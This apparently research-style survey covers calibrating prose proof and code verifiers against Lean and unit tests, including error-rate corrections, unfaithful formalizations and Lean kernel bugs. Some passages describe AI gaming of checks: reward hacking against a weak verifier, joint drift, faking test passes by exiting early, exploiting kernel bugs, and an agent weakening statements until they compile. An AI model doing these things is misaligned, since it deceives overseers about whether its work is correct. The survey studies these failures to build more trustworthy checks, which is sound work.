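# Proof assistants and unit tests as anchors for natural-language verifiers

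## Background: informal proofs, Lean, unit tests and the models that judge prose

A prose verifier is a language model that reads an argument in ordinary language and judges whether it is correct. The argument may be an informal proof, written in the usual mathematical mix of sentences and formulas, or an explanation of what a piece of code does. Researchers use prose verifiers to grade proofs, to choose among several attempts at the same problem, and to supply the reward when they train another model to write proofs. Because a prose verifier can be wrong, researchers need to measure how often it is, and they can compare its verdicts with those of two kinds of mechanical check. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, and a unit test runs a program and compares its output with an expected value. An anchor is a verdict from such a check that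 researchers use as the reference for a prose verifier.

### Proofs without an answer key

A program can mark a problem with a numerical answer by comparing the answer with a key, but a proof that there are infinitely many primes has no such answer. According to *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the proof is correct if every step follows from the ones before it. Someone or something has to read the steps to check this. Answer keys also miss bad reasoning in problems that do have a numerical answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or a lucky error, and that models trained on final-answer rewards often call a proof valid when it has obvious gaps.

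Verifiers receive different inputs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the verifier receives a problem and a candidate solution, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and must find the errors and give a grade from 0 to 7. A prompt printed in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) includes no reference solution and allows no credit for citing a result from a paper unless the solution also proves it. The usual alternative to a model is an expert, who is expensive and not perfectly consistent. When Ospanov and colleagues had two annotators grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad, the grades matched exactly 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

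The first trained verifiers for mathematics checked solutions to word problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label. They knew that some correct answers would come from wrong reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step instead of the whole solution. Verifiers of whole proofs followed in 2025. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) presented expert grades for 435 model-written solutions and an automatic grader whose scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.926 points on a 0–7 scale. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier that scores a proof 0, 0.5 or 1. *ProofVerifier* (2026) got its labels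 from agreement among several models combined with human audits, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues (2026) got theirs from Lean.

The human labels that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023 as PRM800K are still the standard of comparison, and they took a lot of work to collect. Workers read model-written solutions to competition problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral (valid but making no progress). To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current verifier, because labels on obvious mistakes add little to training. The project gathered 1,085,590 step labels. After the researchers dropped the quality-control items and the steps that workers could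 not finish, about 800,000 remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

A verifier trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems when choosing among many attempts per problem. But the labelled solutions were fairly short, and the workers could see the correct final answer while they labelled. For an open-ended proof, they would have no such answer to consult and would need more expertise. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

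A cheaper way to label steps is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a trial of this method with eight completions per step on roughly 500,000 problems. The resulting verifiers were much worse than one trained on human labels at finding the step that went wrong. The method also needs a correct final answer to compare against, so it can't label the steps of a proof without one.

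### Lean, on a theorem of two lines

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof.

```lean
theorem double_eq (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : a + a = b + b := by
  rw [h]
```

The first line is the statement, which introduces two natural numbers, `a` and `b`, and a hypothesis, `h`, that they are equal. The claim, `a + a = b + b`, follows the last colon. The second line is the proof, a single tactic, which is a command that changes what remains to be proved. Lean tracks a current goal, which starts as the claim. The tactic `rw [h]` (for "rewrite") uses the hypothesis to replace each `a` in the goal with `b`. That leaves `b + b = b + b`, which the tactic proves automatically because both sides are identical. Lean then reports that no goals remain.

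Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of type `Nat`. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the object has the right type, which *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes as a mechanical task. Tactics build the object in the background, and a separate component, the kernel, checks it. *ProofBridge* (2025) links people's confidence in Lean to the kernel's small size. Tactics can be large, complicated programs with bugs, but the kernel still checks any object they build.

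Most proofs rely on earlier ones. Mathlib is a large shared library of theorems proved in Lean, covering linear algebra, analysis, probability and many other subjects. Users can cite these theorems by name in their own proofs, as they would cite a textbook.

An error message from Lean shows only that the given text fails to prove the given statement. If the claim were `a + a = b + b + 1`, which is false, the same tactic would leave `b + b = b + b + 1`, and Lean would report an unsolved goal. If the claim were the original, true one but the proof had `rw [k]` typed by mistake for `rw [h]`, Lean would also report an error, this time about an unknown name. To show that a claim is false, someone has to prove its negation, and a claim with neither a proof nor a refutation stays unresolved.

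Lean also can't check mathematics until someone writes it in Lean's language. In autoformalization, a model translates informal mathematics into a formal language. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the translation may omit an assumption, add a condition or reverse an implication, and the result may still have a valid proof. Lean's check therefore applies to the prose only when the formal statement is faithful, meaning it makes the same claim as the informal one.

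### Unit tests, on a function of three lines

Code can be checked mechanically by running it. The following Python function should return the median of a list of numbers. Each `assert` line is a unit test that runs the function on one input and raises an error if the result differs from the value on the right.

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]

assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
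assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([4, 9, 4]) == 4
```

The function passes all three assertions but is still wrong. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]` it returns 3, where the usual definition gives 2.5, and no test uses a list of even length. Gupta and Joshi put Lean and unit tests in the same class, as checkers that run the work, but their verdicts differ greatly in scope. The theorem above holds for every pair of equal numbers, while the tests cover three lists.

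A failed assertion shows only that the function's output and the expected value disagree. The function may be wrong, or the person or model that wrote the expected value may have made a mistake.

A prose explanation of code can also be wrong even when the code passes its tests. Someone might write that this function sorts the list and returns the middle element, or the average of the two middle elements when the length is even. The explanation sounds right, but the code never averages the two middle elements, and a prose verifier that sees only the explanation cannot detect the error.

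### Two kinds of error, and how to correct for them

A false acceptance occurs when a verifier accepts wrong work, such as a proof that divides by a quantity that might be zero. A false rejection occurs when it rejects correct work, such as a valid proof that it fails because the proof takes an unusual route. Most verifiers make both errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that, on a standard set of 500 competition problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Using Lean does not eliminate these errors. Experts who reviewed the output of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks natural-language proofs with Lean's help, found 56 proofs fully correct, but the system had marked 11 of them as containing an error.

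Calibration means measuring these errors against a reference and then adjusting the verifier's scores, its threshold or the rates one reports. An evaluator who knows that a verifier passes 30% of wrong proofs can, for example, discount its pass rate accordingly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the arithmetic. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct work, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. The verifier accepts most of the correct work and some of the wrong work, so the share it accepts is, on average,

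$$p = (1-r)\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta),$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-a}{1-a-r}.$$

Lee and colleagues consider a verifier with $a = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$. If half of the proofs are correct, it accepts 60% of them, and the formula corrects this to 50%. If 90% are correct, it accepts 84%, so the raw figure is too low. The two biases cancel only when 75% of the proofs are correct. A raw score of 30% corrects to zero, because the verifier would accept 30% of the proofs even if all of them were wrong.

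Estimating $a$ and $r$ requires a calibration set, a sample of work that has both the verifier's verdict and a trusted label. Lee and colleagues use human labels. A Lean verdict or the result of running a test suite can serve as the trusted label at lower cost, for the parts of the work that Lean or the tests can check.

The correction also assumes that the measured error rates still hold for the work being scored, which can easily fail when the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. Its false acceptance rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%. Suppose an evaluator calibrated on the weak generator and then scored the strong one. If half of the new responses were correct and false rejections stayed at 10%, the raw score would be about 87% and the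 corrected score about 94%, so the outdated calibration would move the estimate further from the true 50%.

### Joint drift

Training can produce this kind of shift by itself when a generator writes proofs and is rewarded according to a verifier's score. If the verifier tends to miss a certain gap, such as an induction with an unproved base case, the generator is rewarded for proofs with that gap and writes more of them. If the verifier is then trained on the generator's proofs, with labels derived from its own earlier verdicts, proofs with the gap enter the training data labeled as correct. The result is joint drift, in which the two models agree more and more, partly on incorrect proofs. Judged by the two models alone, this growing agreement looks like progress. The training of DeepSeekMath-V2 has roughly this structure. Labels from the models themselves replaced human annotation for the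 last two rounds, though Shao and colleagues report that checks found those labels in good agreement with expert judgment.

Drift can also make a generator less useful. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a code generator and a code verifier together, with test cases as the ground truth, and describes a collapse in which the generator starts producing plainly bad solutions. The verifier can easily reject these and is rewarded for doing so.

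A check independent of both the model being trained and its verifier can expose reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the verifier. The reward under that verifier rose sharply, while the reward under a stronger reference panel rose much less and then levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, one run's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward would not have revealed this decline. The paper treats the panel as a better reference than the verifier, but not as ground truth. Lean can provide an independent check for proofs, and executed tests can do so for code. Neither depends on another model's judgment once the formal statement or the tests are in place.

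## What a passed or failed check shows about the prose

An informal proof that the square of an odd number is odd might write the number as $n = 2k+1$, for some whole number $k$, and then say that $n^2 = 4k^2 + 1$, which is one more than a multiple of 4 and therefore odd. The claim is true, but the proof is wrong because $(2k+1)^2 = 4k^2 + 4k + 1$. A prose verifier should reject the proof, but Lean can still accept a formal version of it in more than one way.

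A translator might copy the argument line by line and, when Lean can't verify the equation, write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean then issues a warning instead of an error, so a script that checks only for errors records a success. The translator might instead add the assumption $k = 0$. The equation then holds, every formal line matches a line of the prose, and the proof has no gaps, but the theorem covers only the number 1. Or the translator might ignore the prose and cite a library theorem that the product of two odd numbers is odd, which gives a complete proof of the right statement by a different argument.

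Lean's acceptance of a formal proof shows that the informal proof is correct only if three premises hold. The checker must be sound and the formal proof must have no gaps or extra axioms, the formal statement must be faithful to the informal one, and the formal proof must follow the informal steps. Any one of these premises can fail while the other two hold.

Someone grading a prose proof has to check its steps, which someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore. Wang and colleagues point out that if a proof derives $b$ from $a$ and then $c$ from $b$, a formal proof that $a$ implies $c$ leaves both steps unchecked. A stronger automatic prover makes this worse because it can more easily get from $a$ to $c$ without the bad step.

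Even for prominent results, people can dispute whether the formal statement matches the prose. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that the Lean proof released for an OpenAI result in physics establishes a weaker kind of existence than is required by the prize problem named in the company's announcement. This objection would still apply even if Lean had checked every line correctly.

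### Rejections and test results

Even after the equation is corrected to $4k^2 + 4k + 1$, Lean can reject the proof because of a slip in the translation. We can conclude from a rejection that the prose is wrong only if a correct proof would have been translated and checked successfully. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, list the places where a pipeline for checking answers can fail. The statement may not fit Lean's types, the library may lack a needed fact, or the search for a proof may run out of time. They therefore treat an answer without a proof as unresolved.

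A formal refutation is much stronger evidence. If Lean proves the negation of a faithful formalization of a claim, no informal proof of that claim can be correct. The refutation still depends on the checker being sound and the translation being accurate, but nobody has to match it to the prose line by line.

Inferring from passing tests that the code and its explanation are right requires further assumptions, which the three-line median function from the previous section can illustrate. First, the test program must have run the comparisons. A submission that exits with a success code before the first assertion would look like a pass. Second, the expected values must be right. The faulty function passes a test that expects 3 as the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and a correct function fails it. Third, the function must behave on other inputs as it does on the tested ones, which the faulty function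 doesn't.

Even if a passed test shows that the code is correct, it doesn't show that the explanation describes that code. A function that correctly finds the median by sorting the list could come with the false claim that it finds it without sorting. A failed test shows that the code is wrong only if correct code would have passed, and correct code may fail if a library is missing or the time limit is too short.

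### Gaps, axioms and the kernel

Lean's users can do more with automated tools to make sure the premise about the checker holds than they can for the other premises. The faulty proof about odd squares shows why looking only at the final theorem isn't enough.

```lean
theorem square_step (k : Nat) :
    (2 * k + 1) * (2 * k + 1) = 4 * (k * k) + 1 := by
  sorry

theorem odd_square (k : Nat) :
    ((2 * k + 1) * (2 * k + 1)) % 2 = 1 := by
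  rw [square_step]
  omega

#print axioms odd_square
```

The first theorem is the false equation, which for $k = 1$ becomes $9 = 5$. The second theorem uses it to show that the square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2, and the tactic `omega` finishes the arithmetic. The second theorem contains no `sorry`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows the double tick for a proved theorem even when it relies on an earlier theorem that is incomplete.

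The last line of the code shows the problem by making Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list includes `sorryAx`, the axiom that every placeholder uses. A clean list contains no axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the standard axioms of Lean's logic.

Any other axiom on the list is an assumption that someone added. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat, says an axiom could stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warns of contradictory variables declared before a theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, and the list doesn't show these variables because they become hypotheses of the theorem instead of axioms.

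Another entry can come from native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. This is fast, but the proof then also depends on the compiler being correct, and outside checkers can't recheck the computation.

Listing axioms still relies on Lean's own records. A program that runs inside Lean can add a theorem to those records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker guards against this by rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel. It doesn't guard against a file that changes what the statement means, for instance by redefining the plus sign.

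The Reference recommends a stricter tool for that, called comparator. The evaluator writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox that limits what the submission's code can access. It then compares the submission's statement, and the definitions it uses, with those in the trusted file, checks the axioms against a permitted list, and replays the proof through the kernel. Rute had called for such a tool in May 2025 and was willing for it to reject some valid proofs as long as it never accepted an invalid one.

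The Reference reserves this strictest procedure for high-risk uses, but it also counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. An anchor for model-written proofs therefore seems to need checking at or near this level of strictness.

Even with comparator, the question must be posed carefully. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes a challenge that leaves a definition blank and asks for a proof that the blank is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can fill the blank with the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one trivial step. The page tells users to have another reviewer, possibly a person, look at every solution of this type.

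That leaves the kernel, which is small but not free of errors. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another open problem, that contained no `sorry`. skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that the kernel skipped a type check on certain definitions, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes for the release that contained the fix, adds that the bug also got past comparator.

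Comparator can also run nanoda, an independently written kernel, as a second check. Nanoda didn't have the July bug, but a week-old version had an unrelated one, and the Collatz file passed both kernels.

In September the developers closed three more routes to a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), nanoda also accepted the false proof from one of them. Another overflowed a memory counter, which required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. All three needed deliberately constructed input that ordinary source code would not produce.

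Checking with several kernels is still much better than checking with one, though how much better depends on how independently people wrote them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a complete checker written in Lean, which let Carneiro begin proving parts of it correct. It could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel. It still shared the July bug, because its code for the affected definitions was a port of the original. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, plans to make rechecking with several kernels a routine command by February 2027.

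For an evaluator who translates a few thousand informal proofs to calibrate a verifier, kernel bugs are probably a minor worry compared with unfaithful translation. Bourigault and colleagues audited the proofs their pipeline had found and judged only about 43% of them faithful to the original problem. Kernel bugs matter more when a model is rewarded for every proof Lean accepts, because training would then favour any exploit the model stumbled on.

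### Filling the two-by-two table

An evaluator calibrates a verifier by running it and the anchor on the same items and counting the four combinations of verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives such a table from a study of scientific peer review. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, decided whether two items from different reviewers were similar, using a calibration set of 164 pairs.

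| | Reference: similar | Reference: not similar |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge: similar | 61 | 3 |
| Judge: not similar | 9 | 91 |

Each column gives one error rate. The judge missed 9 of the 70 similar pairs, so its false rejection rate $r$ is 12.9%, and it wrongly labeled 3 of the 94 others similar, so its false acceptance rate $a$ is 3.2%. The correction from the previous section, $\theta = (p-a)/(1-a-r)$, estimates the true share $\theta$ of similar pairs from the share $p$ that the judge labels similar. If the judge labeled 10% of a large collection similar, the estimate would be about 8.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula, which is named after Rogan and Gladen, to their 1978 paper.

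The peer-review study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, including pairs in which both reviewers were human, although the calibration set contained no such pairs. The study describes it as plausible but untested that the judge's error rates carry over. Calibrating a prose verifier on short proofs and then using it on long ones would require a similar assumption.

A small calibration set also leaves a good deal of uncertainty. For $n$ scored items, and a calibration set with $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

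$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(1-a-r)^2}.$$

Suppose a verifier with $a = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$ is calibrated on 100 right and 100 wrong proofs, then run on so many new ones that the first term is negligible. If half of the new proofs are right, the 95% interval extends about 9 percentage points on either side of the estimate. When most of the new proofs are wrong, the false acceptance rate matters more, so labeling extra wrong proofs helps more than labeling extra right ones.

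*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, $1-a-r$, is small, which happens when a verifier accepts wrong work almost as often as right work. With $a = 0.5$ and $r = 0.4$, the same 200 labels would give an interval of nearly 70 points either way, which is too wide to be useful.

*Bias and Uncertainty* compares this correction with another, PPI++, which starts from the share of right items in the calibration set and adjusts it by how much the verifier's pass rate has changed:

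$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\mathrm{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\mathrm{cal}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the true share of right items in the calibration set, $\hat p_{\mathrm{cal}}$ and $\hat p$ are the verifier's pass rates on that set and on the new items, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. PPI++ assumes that the calibration items come from the generator under evaluation. Suppose a verifier with $a = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$ is calibrated on a set that is half right and then scores a generator that is right 90% of the time. Its pass rate rises from 60% to 84%. With $\lambda = 1$, PPI++ gives $50 + 24 = 74\%$, while Rogan-Gladen gives 90%.

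Lee and colleagues claim this advantage for the older formula when the calibration and test sets differ. The advantage holds only while $a$ and $r$ stay fixed.

### When the anchor makes mistakes too

So far we have assumed that the reference labels are correct, but tests often mislabel some programs. Suppose there are 1,000 programs, 500 of them correct, and each has an explanation that is correct exactly when the program is. The verifier reads the explanations and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones, which is 50 programs.

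An evaluator who trusts the tests counts 550 items as correct and 450 as wrong. The tests passed 50 wrong items, and the verifier's measured error rates depend on how many of those it accepts. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, it accepts 20% of them, or 10. If it makes the same mistakes as the tests, it accepts all 50. In both cases it accepts 100 wrong items in total.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
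|---|---:|---:|
| Tests pass, verifier accepts | 460 | 500 |
| Tests pass, verifier rejects | 90 | 50 |
| Tests fail, verifier accepts | 90 | 50 |
| Tests fail, verifier rejects | 360 | 400 |
| Measured acceptance of right work | 83.6% | 90.9% |
| Measured false acceptance | 20% | 11.1% |

With independent errors, the verifier looks a little worse than it is, because its rejections of 40 wrong items that had passed the tests count as errors. Its false acceptance rate is correctly measured at 20%. With shared errors, the verifier looks better on both counts, and its false acceptance rate is measured at little more than half its true value.

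Correcting the verifier's pass rate on these 1,000 items can't reveal the problem, because the raw rate is 55% and both columns give a corrected rate of 55%, which is the tests' own pass rate. The problem appears when the same correction is applied to new items. If another generator is right only 20% of the time and the verifier's true error rates stay the same, the verifier accepts 34% of the new items. Correcting that rate with the independent-errors column gives 22%, while using the shared-errors column gives about 29%.

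A test suite and a verifier can miss the same error. For example, the tests may include no list of even length, and a verifier reading the explanation may not check that case either, particularly if similar models produced both the tests and the verdict. Reviewing the disagreements between them would not uncover such errors, so someone has to examine a sample of the items that both accepted.

An evaluator who knows roughly how many wrong items the tests missed can at least put bounds on the verifier's false acceptance rate. In the shared-errors column, the verifier accepted 50 of the 450 wrong items that the tests caught, and it could have accepted any number of the 50 they missed. Its actual false acceptance rate across all 500 wrong items is therefore between 10% and 20%.

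### Other references for the same job

Matching the final answer against a key takes almost no effort and needs no translation into Lean. It works for nearly all problems with a numerical answer, so it makes a sensible first filter. But when it is used as the reference for scoring a prose verifier, the verifier loses points for flagging flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

Human graders read the prose itself, so they don't have to check that a formal statement matches it, and they can grade proofs that no current system can formalize. But they are expensive and not fully consistent, and they may find model-written work unusually hard to judge. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that bad writing used to reveal weak mathematicians, but that AI has made this signal unreliable because its proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

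Some proofs are also too long to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that an Anthropic researcher announced in November 2026. Lean FRO ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it. People can still read the statement of such a theorem and the definitions behind it, and their time is best spent there.

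Measuring agreement among models, or among repeated attempts by one model, requires neither experts nor Lean. In Bourigault and colleagues' experiment on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, taking the most common final answer was 91% accurate, so a formal check there has to beat a strong baseline that is easy to run. Voting works partly because wrong answers can differ from one another, while right answers match. But a verdict on a proof has only two possible values, so wrong verdicts match too, and five models that overlook the same missing case will all judge the proof correct.

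Lean's kernel shares no such habits with a prose verifier, but the model that translates the proof into Lean may well share some. If that model and the verifier misread an ambiguous problem in the same way, they will agree on a wrong proof, just as the tests and the verifier did.

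## Whether the formal statement makes the same claim as the informal one

A formal statement is faithful if it makes the same claim as the prose. A statement can compile, and even have a proof, without being faithful. It compiles if every name in it exists and every expression has a suitable type. For example, a translator that turned every problem into `1 = 1` would produce statements that all compile and have one-word proofs. A faithful statement also need not be provable. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, takes about a line of Lean to state, but nobody has proved it.

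Real translation errors are usually less obvious, but Lean accepts them too. In the code below, each theorem is an incorrect translation of the prose in its comment.

```lean
-- If the square of n is even, then n is even.
theorem reversed (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 0) : n * n % 2 = 0 := by
  simp [Nat.mul_mod, h]

-- Twelve candies, four for each child. How many children? Answer: 3.
theorem dropped : ∃ m : Nat, 12 = 3 * m := ⟨4, rfl⟩

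-- 6 is a perfect number.
def IsPerfect (n : Nat) : Prop := True
theorem vacuous : IsPerfect 6 := trivial

-- A problem whose answer is 129.
theorem bare_existence : ∃ n : Nat, n > 125 ∧ n = 129 := ⟨129, by decide⟩
```

The first theorem swaps the hypothesis and conclusion of the prose claim. A proof that even numbers have even squares would prove the formal theorem but not the prose claim.

The candy problem is simplified from an example in Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. The translation drops the condition that each child gets four candies, leaving only the claim that 3 divides 12. The wrong answer 6 would also pass, because 6 divides 12 too.

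A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, but the definition above makes every number perfect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026, *LEAN-GAP*) are translating the exercises of a graduate algebra textbook into Lean, and they found 14 such definitions in the output of OpenAI's GPT-5. A weaker model produced 85 theorems whose entire conclusion was `True`.

The last theorem, from Bourigault and colleagues, shows that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, but leaves out whatever the problem asked for. It would be just as easy to prove with 130 in place of 129.

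Other errors come from Lean's conventions. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean's libraries fill in values where ordinary mathematics has none. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so `1 - 2` equals 0. One exercise in LEAN-GAP is to prove that, for an odd prime $p$ and a positive integer $n$, $(1+p)^{p^{n-2}}$ is not congruent to 1 modulo $p^n$. This makes no sense for $n = 1$, where the exponent would be $p^{-1}$. In Lean the exponent becomes $p^0 = 1$, and the statement is false for $p = 3$ because 4 is congruent to 1 modulo 3. An automatic prover found this counterexample. The translation had closely followed the textbook, which omitted the condition $n \ge 2$, and the team then added it.

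A translation can also misrepresent its source by fixing a mistake in it. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), annotators judge only whether a formalization matches its source, not whether the conclusion follows, so a translation that reproduces a gap in the source passes. This seems to be the right rule for an anchor, because otherwise a faulty proof that the translator repaired without saying so would enter the calibration set labeled correct.

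### An audit of 314 proved statements

The previous section's figure, that 43% of proved statements were faithful, comes from Bourigault and colleagues' work on COVCAL, a rule for deciding when to trust Lean's verdict on an answer. A 7-billion-parameter model translated competition problems and candidate answers into Lean, and a search program proved 314 of the resulting statements. Another program sorted these into four classes.

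| Class | Typical statement | Share of the 314 | Faithful when a person checked |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Genuine | A true arithmetic identity | 40.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Structural | A true claim about divisors, or one with "there exists" | 33.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Trivial | `X = X` | 22.9% | None |
| Spurious | An identity that the program took to be false | 2.5% | The program was wrong |

The first two classes make up 73.6% of the statements, and an automatic check would count them all as true and non-trivial. But when one annotator read 45 examples from across the classes, none of the structural statements in the sample matched its problem. The spurious statements, such as $3/20 = 0.15$, turned out to be true, as expected of statements that Lean had proved. Bourigault and colleagues weighted the results by the size of each class and got about 43%.

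This is nearly the same as adding the genuine and spurious classes together, so the estimate depends heavily on a dozen statements. Six out of six is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as low as 54%, and none out of six with a rate as high as 46%. The figure could be well off in either direction, and it describes only one small translator. The audit is stronger evidence that a program can't establish faithfulness by confirming that a statement is true and not an obvious tautology.

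### Better translators, and what compiling hides

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the problem with stronger systems and more human reviewers. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. The best was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 of the statements (87.2%), but two model judges accepted only 131 (57.7%) as faithful. Three blinded reviewers then read all 67 rejected translations, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed that 54 were unfaithful. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled made a different claim from the original statement.

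Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more faithful translations, but also more unfaithful ones that compiled. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 compiled 54 statements, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With error messages as its only tool, it compiled 203, of which the judges accepted 127 and rejected 76. An agent can get a statement to compile by removing or weakening the part that Lean rejects. When the agent had access to error messages, the judges accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements presumably need more steps anyway, but a long series of repairs is still a useful warning sign.

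LEAN-GAP shows a similar gap. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got at least part of its translation to compile for 95.5% of the textbook's 1,966 exercises, while a model judge rated 51.2% of its files faithful. Lee and colleagues didn't calibrate this judge against experts and use its ratings only to compare systems. For the 430 exercises they have released so far, one person prepared each formal statement and a second reviewed it. They found that comparing the formal statements with the informal ones was the slowest and subtlest part of the project, although the material was standard and the reviewers were mathematicians and advanced graduate students.

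People make these errors too. One exercise is to prove that the inverse of a product $a_1a_2\cdots a_n$ in a group is the product of the inverses in reverse order. The first formal version, written by hand, kept the inverses in their original order, which makes the statement false whenever the order of multiplication matters. The team used Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, as a second reader, and it flagged the mistake.

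### Translating back, and proving equivalence

In back-translation, a model turns the formal statement back into prose, and a person or second model compares the result with the original. Builders of large datasets use this as a filter because it needs no reference statement and people who don't know Lean can do the comparison. But back-translation can hide errors. If `n` is a natural number, a model will probably translate `n - 2` as "n minus 2", which looks right even though Lean's subtraction stops at zero. A model that recognises a well-known theorem may also add a condition missing from the formal statement. If a second model does the comparison, the check still depends on a model's judgment about prose.

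If a trusted formal statement already exists, Lean can help check whether a new one is equivalent to it. A prover tries to derive each statement from the other, and the two are equivalent if Lean accepts both proofs. Zhang and colleagues used this method to compare 40 expert-confirmed translations with other accepted translations of the same textbook statements. Lean certified 113 of 183 pairs as equivalent, including 67 in which the two statements had different forms. The other 70 pairs remained unresolved.

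Proving equivalence is also not enough to show that two theorems make the same claim. If both are true, each follows from the other, because a prover can ignore the premise and prove the conclusion from scratch. The reversed theorem about even squares is "equivalent" to the correct one in this sense. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a method that checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. This helps, but a proof can use a statement without needing it, and stronger provers will find it easier to prove the conclusion without relying on the premise.

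The reference may also be wrong. For *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025), an expert examined human-written reference statements and found every kind of error the study tracked. The study chose these statements because they were hard to formalize, so its results don't show how common such errors usually are.

### Models as judges of faithfulness

Most new problems have no reference statement, so researchers usually ask a model whether the formal and informal versions match. Zhang and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each graded translations from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled and both grades were at least 9.

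An expert reviewed 70 of the agent's translations that had passed and agreed with 67 of them (95.7%). On a separate random sample from Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, the rule matched the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. The rule's rejections were much less reliable. Of the seven Aristotle translations that compiled but failed the rule, the reviewers considered three faithful.

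The same group had reported an even higher figure earlier in the year in Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, where one expert agreed with 135 of 138 acceptances. But the expert could see the judges' scores and looked at no rejections, so the later, blinded audits are stronger evidence.

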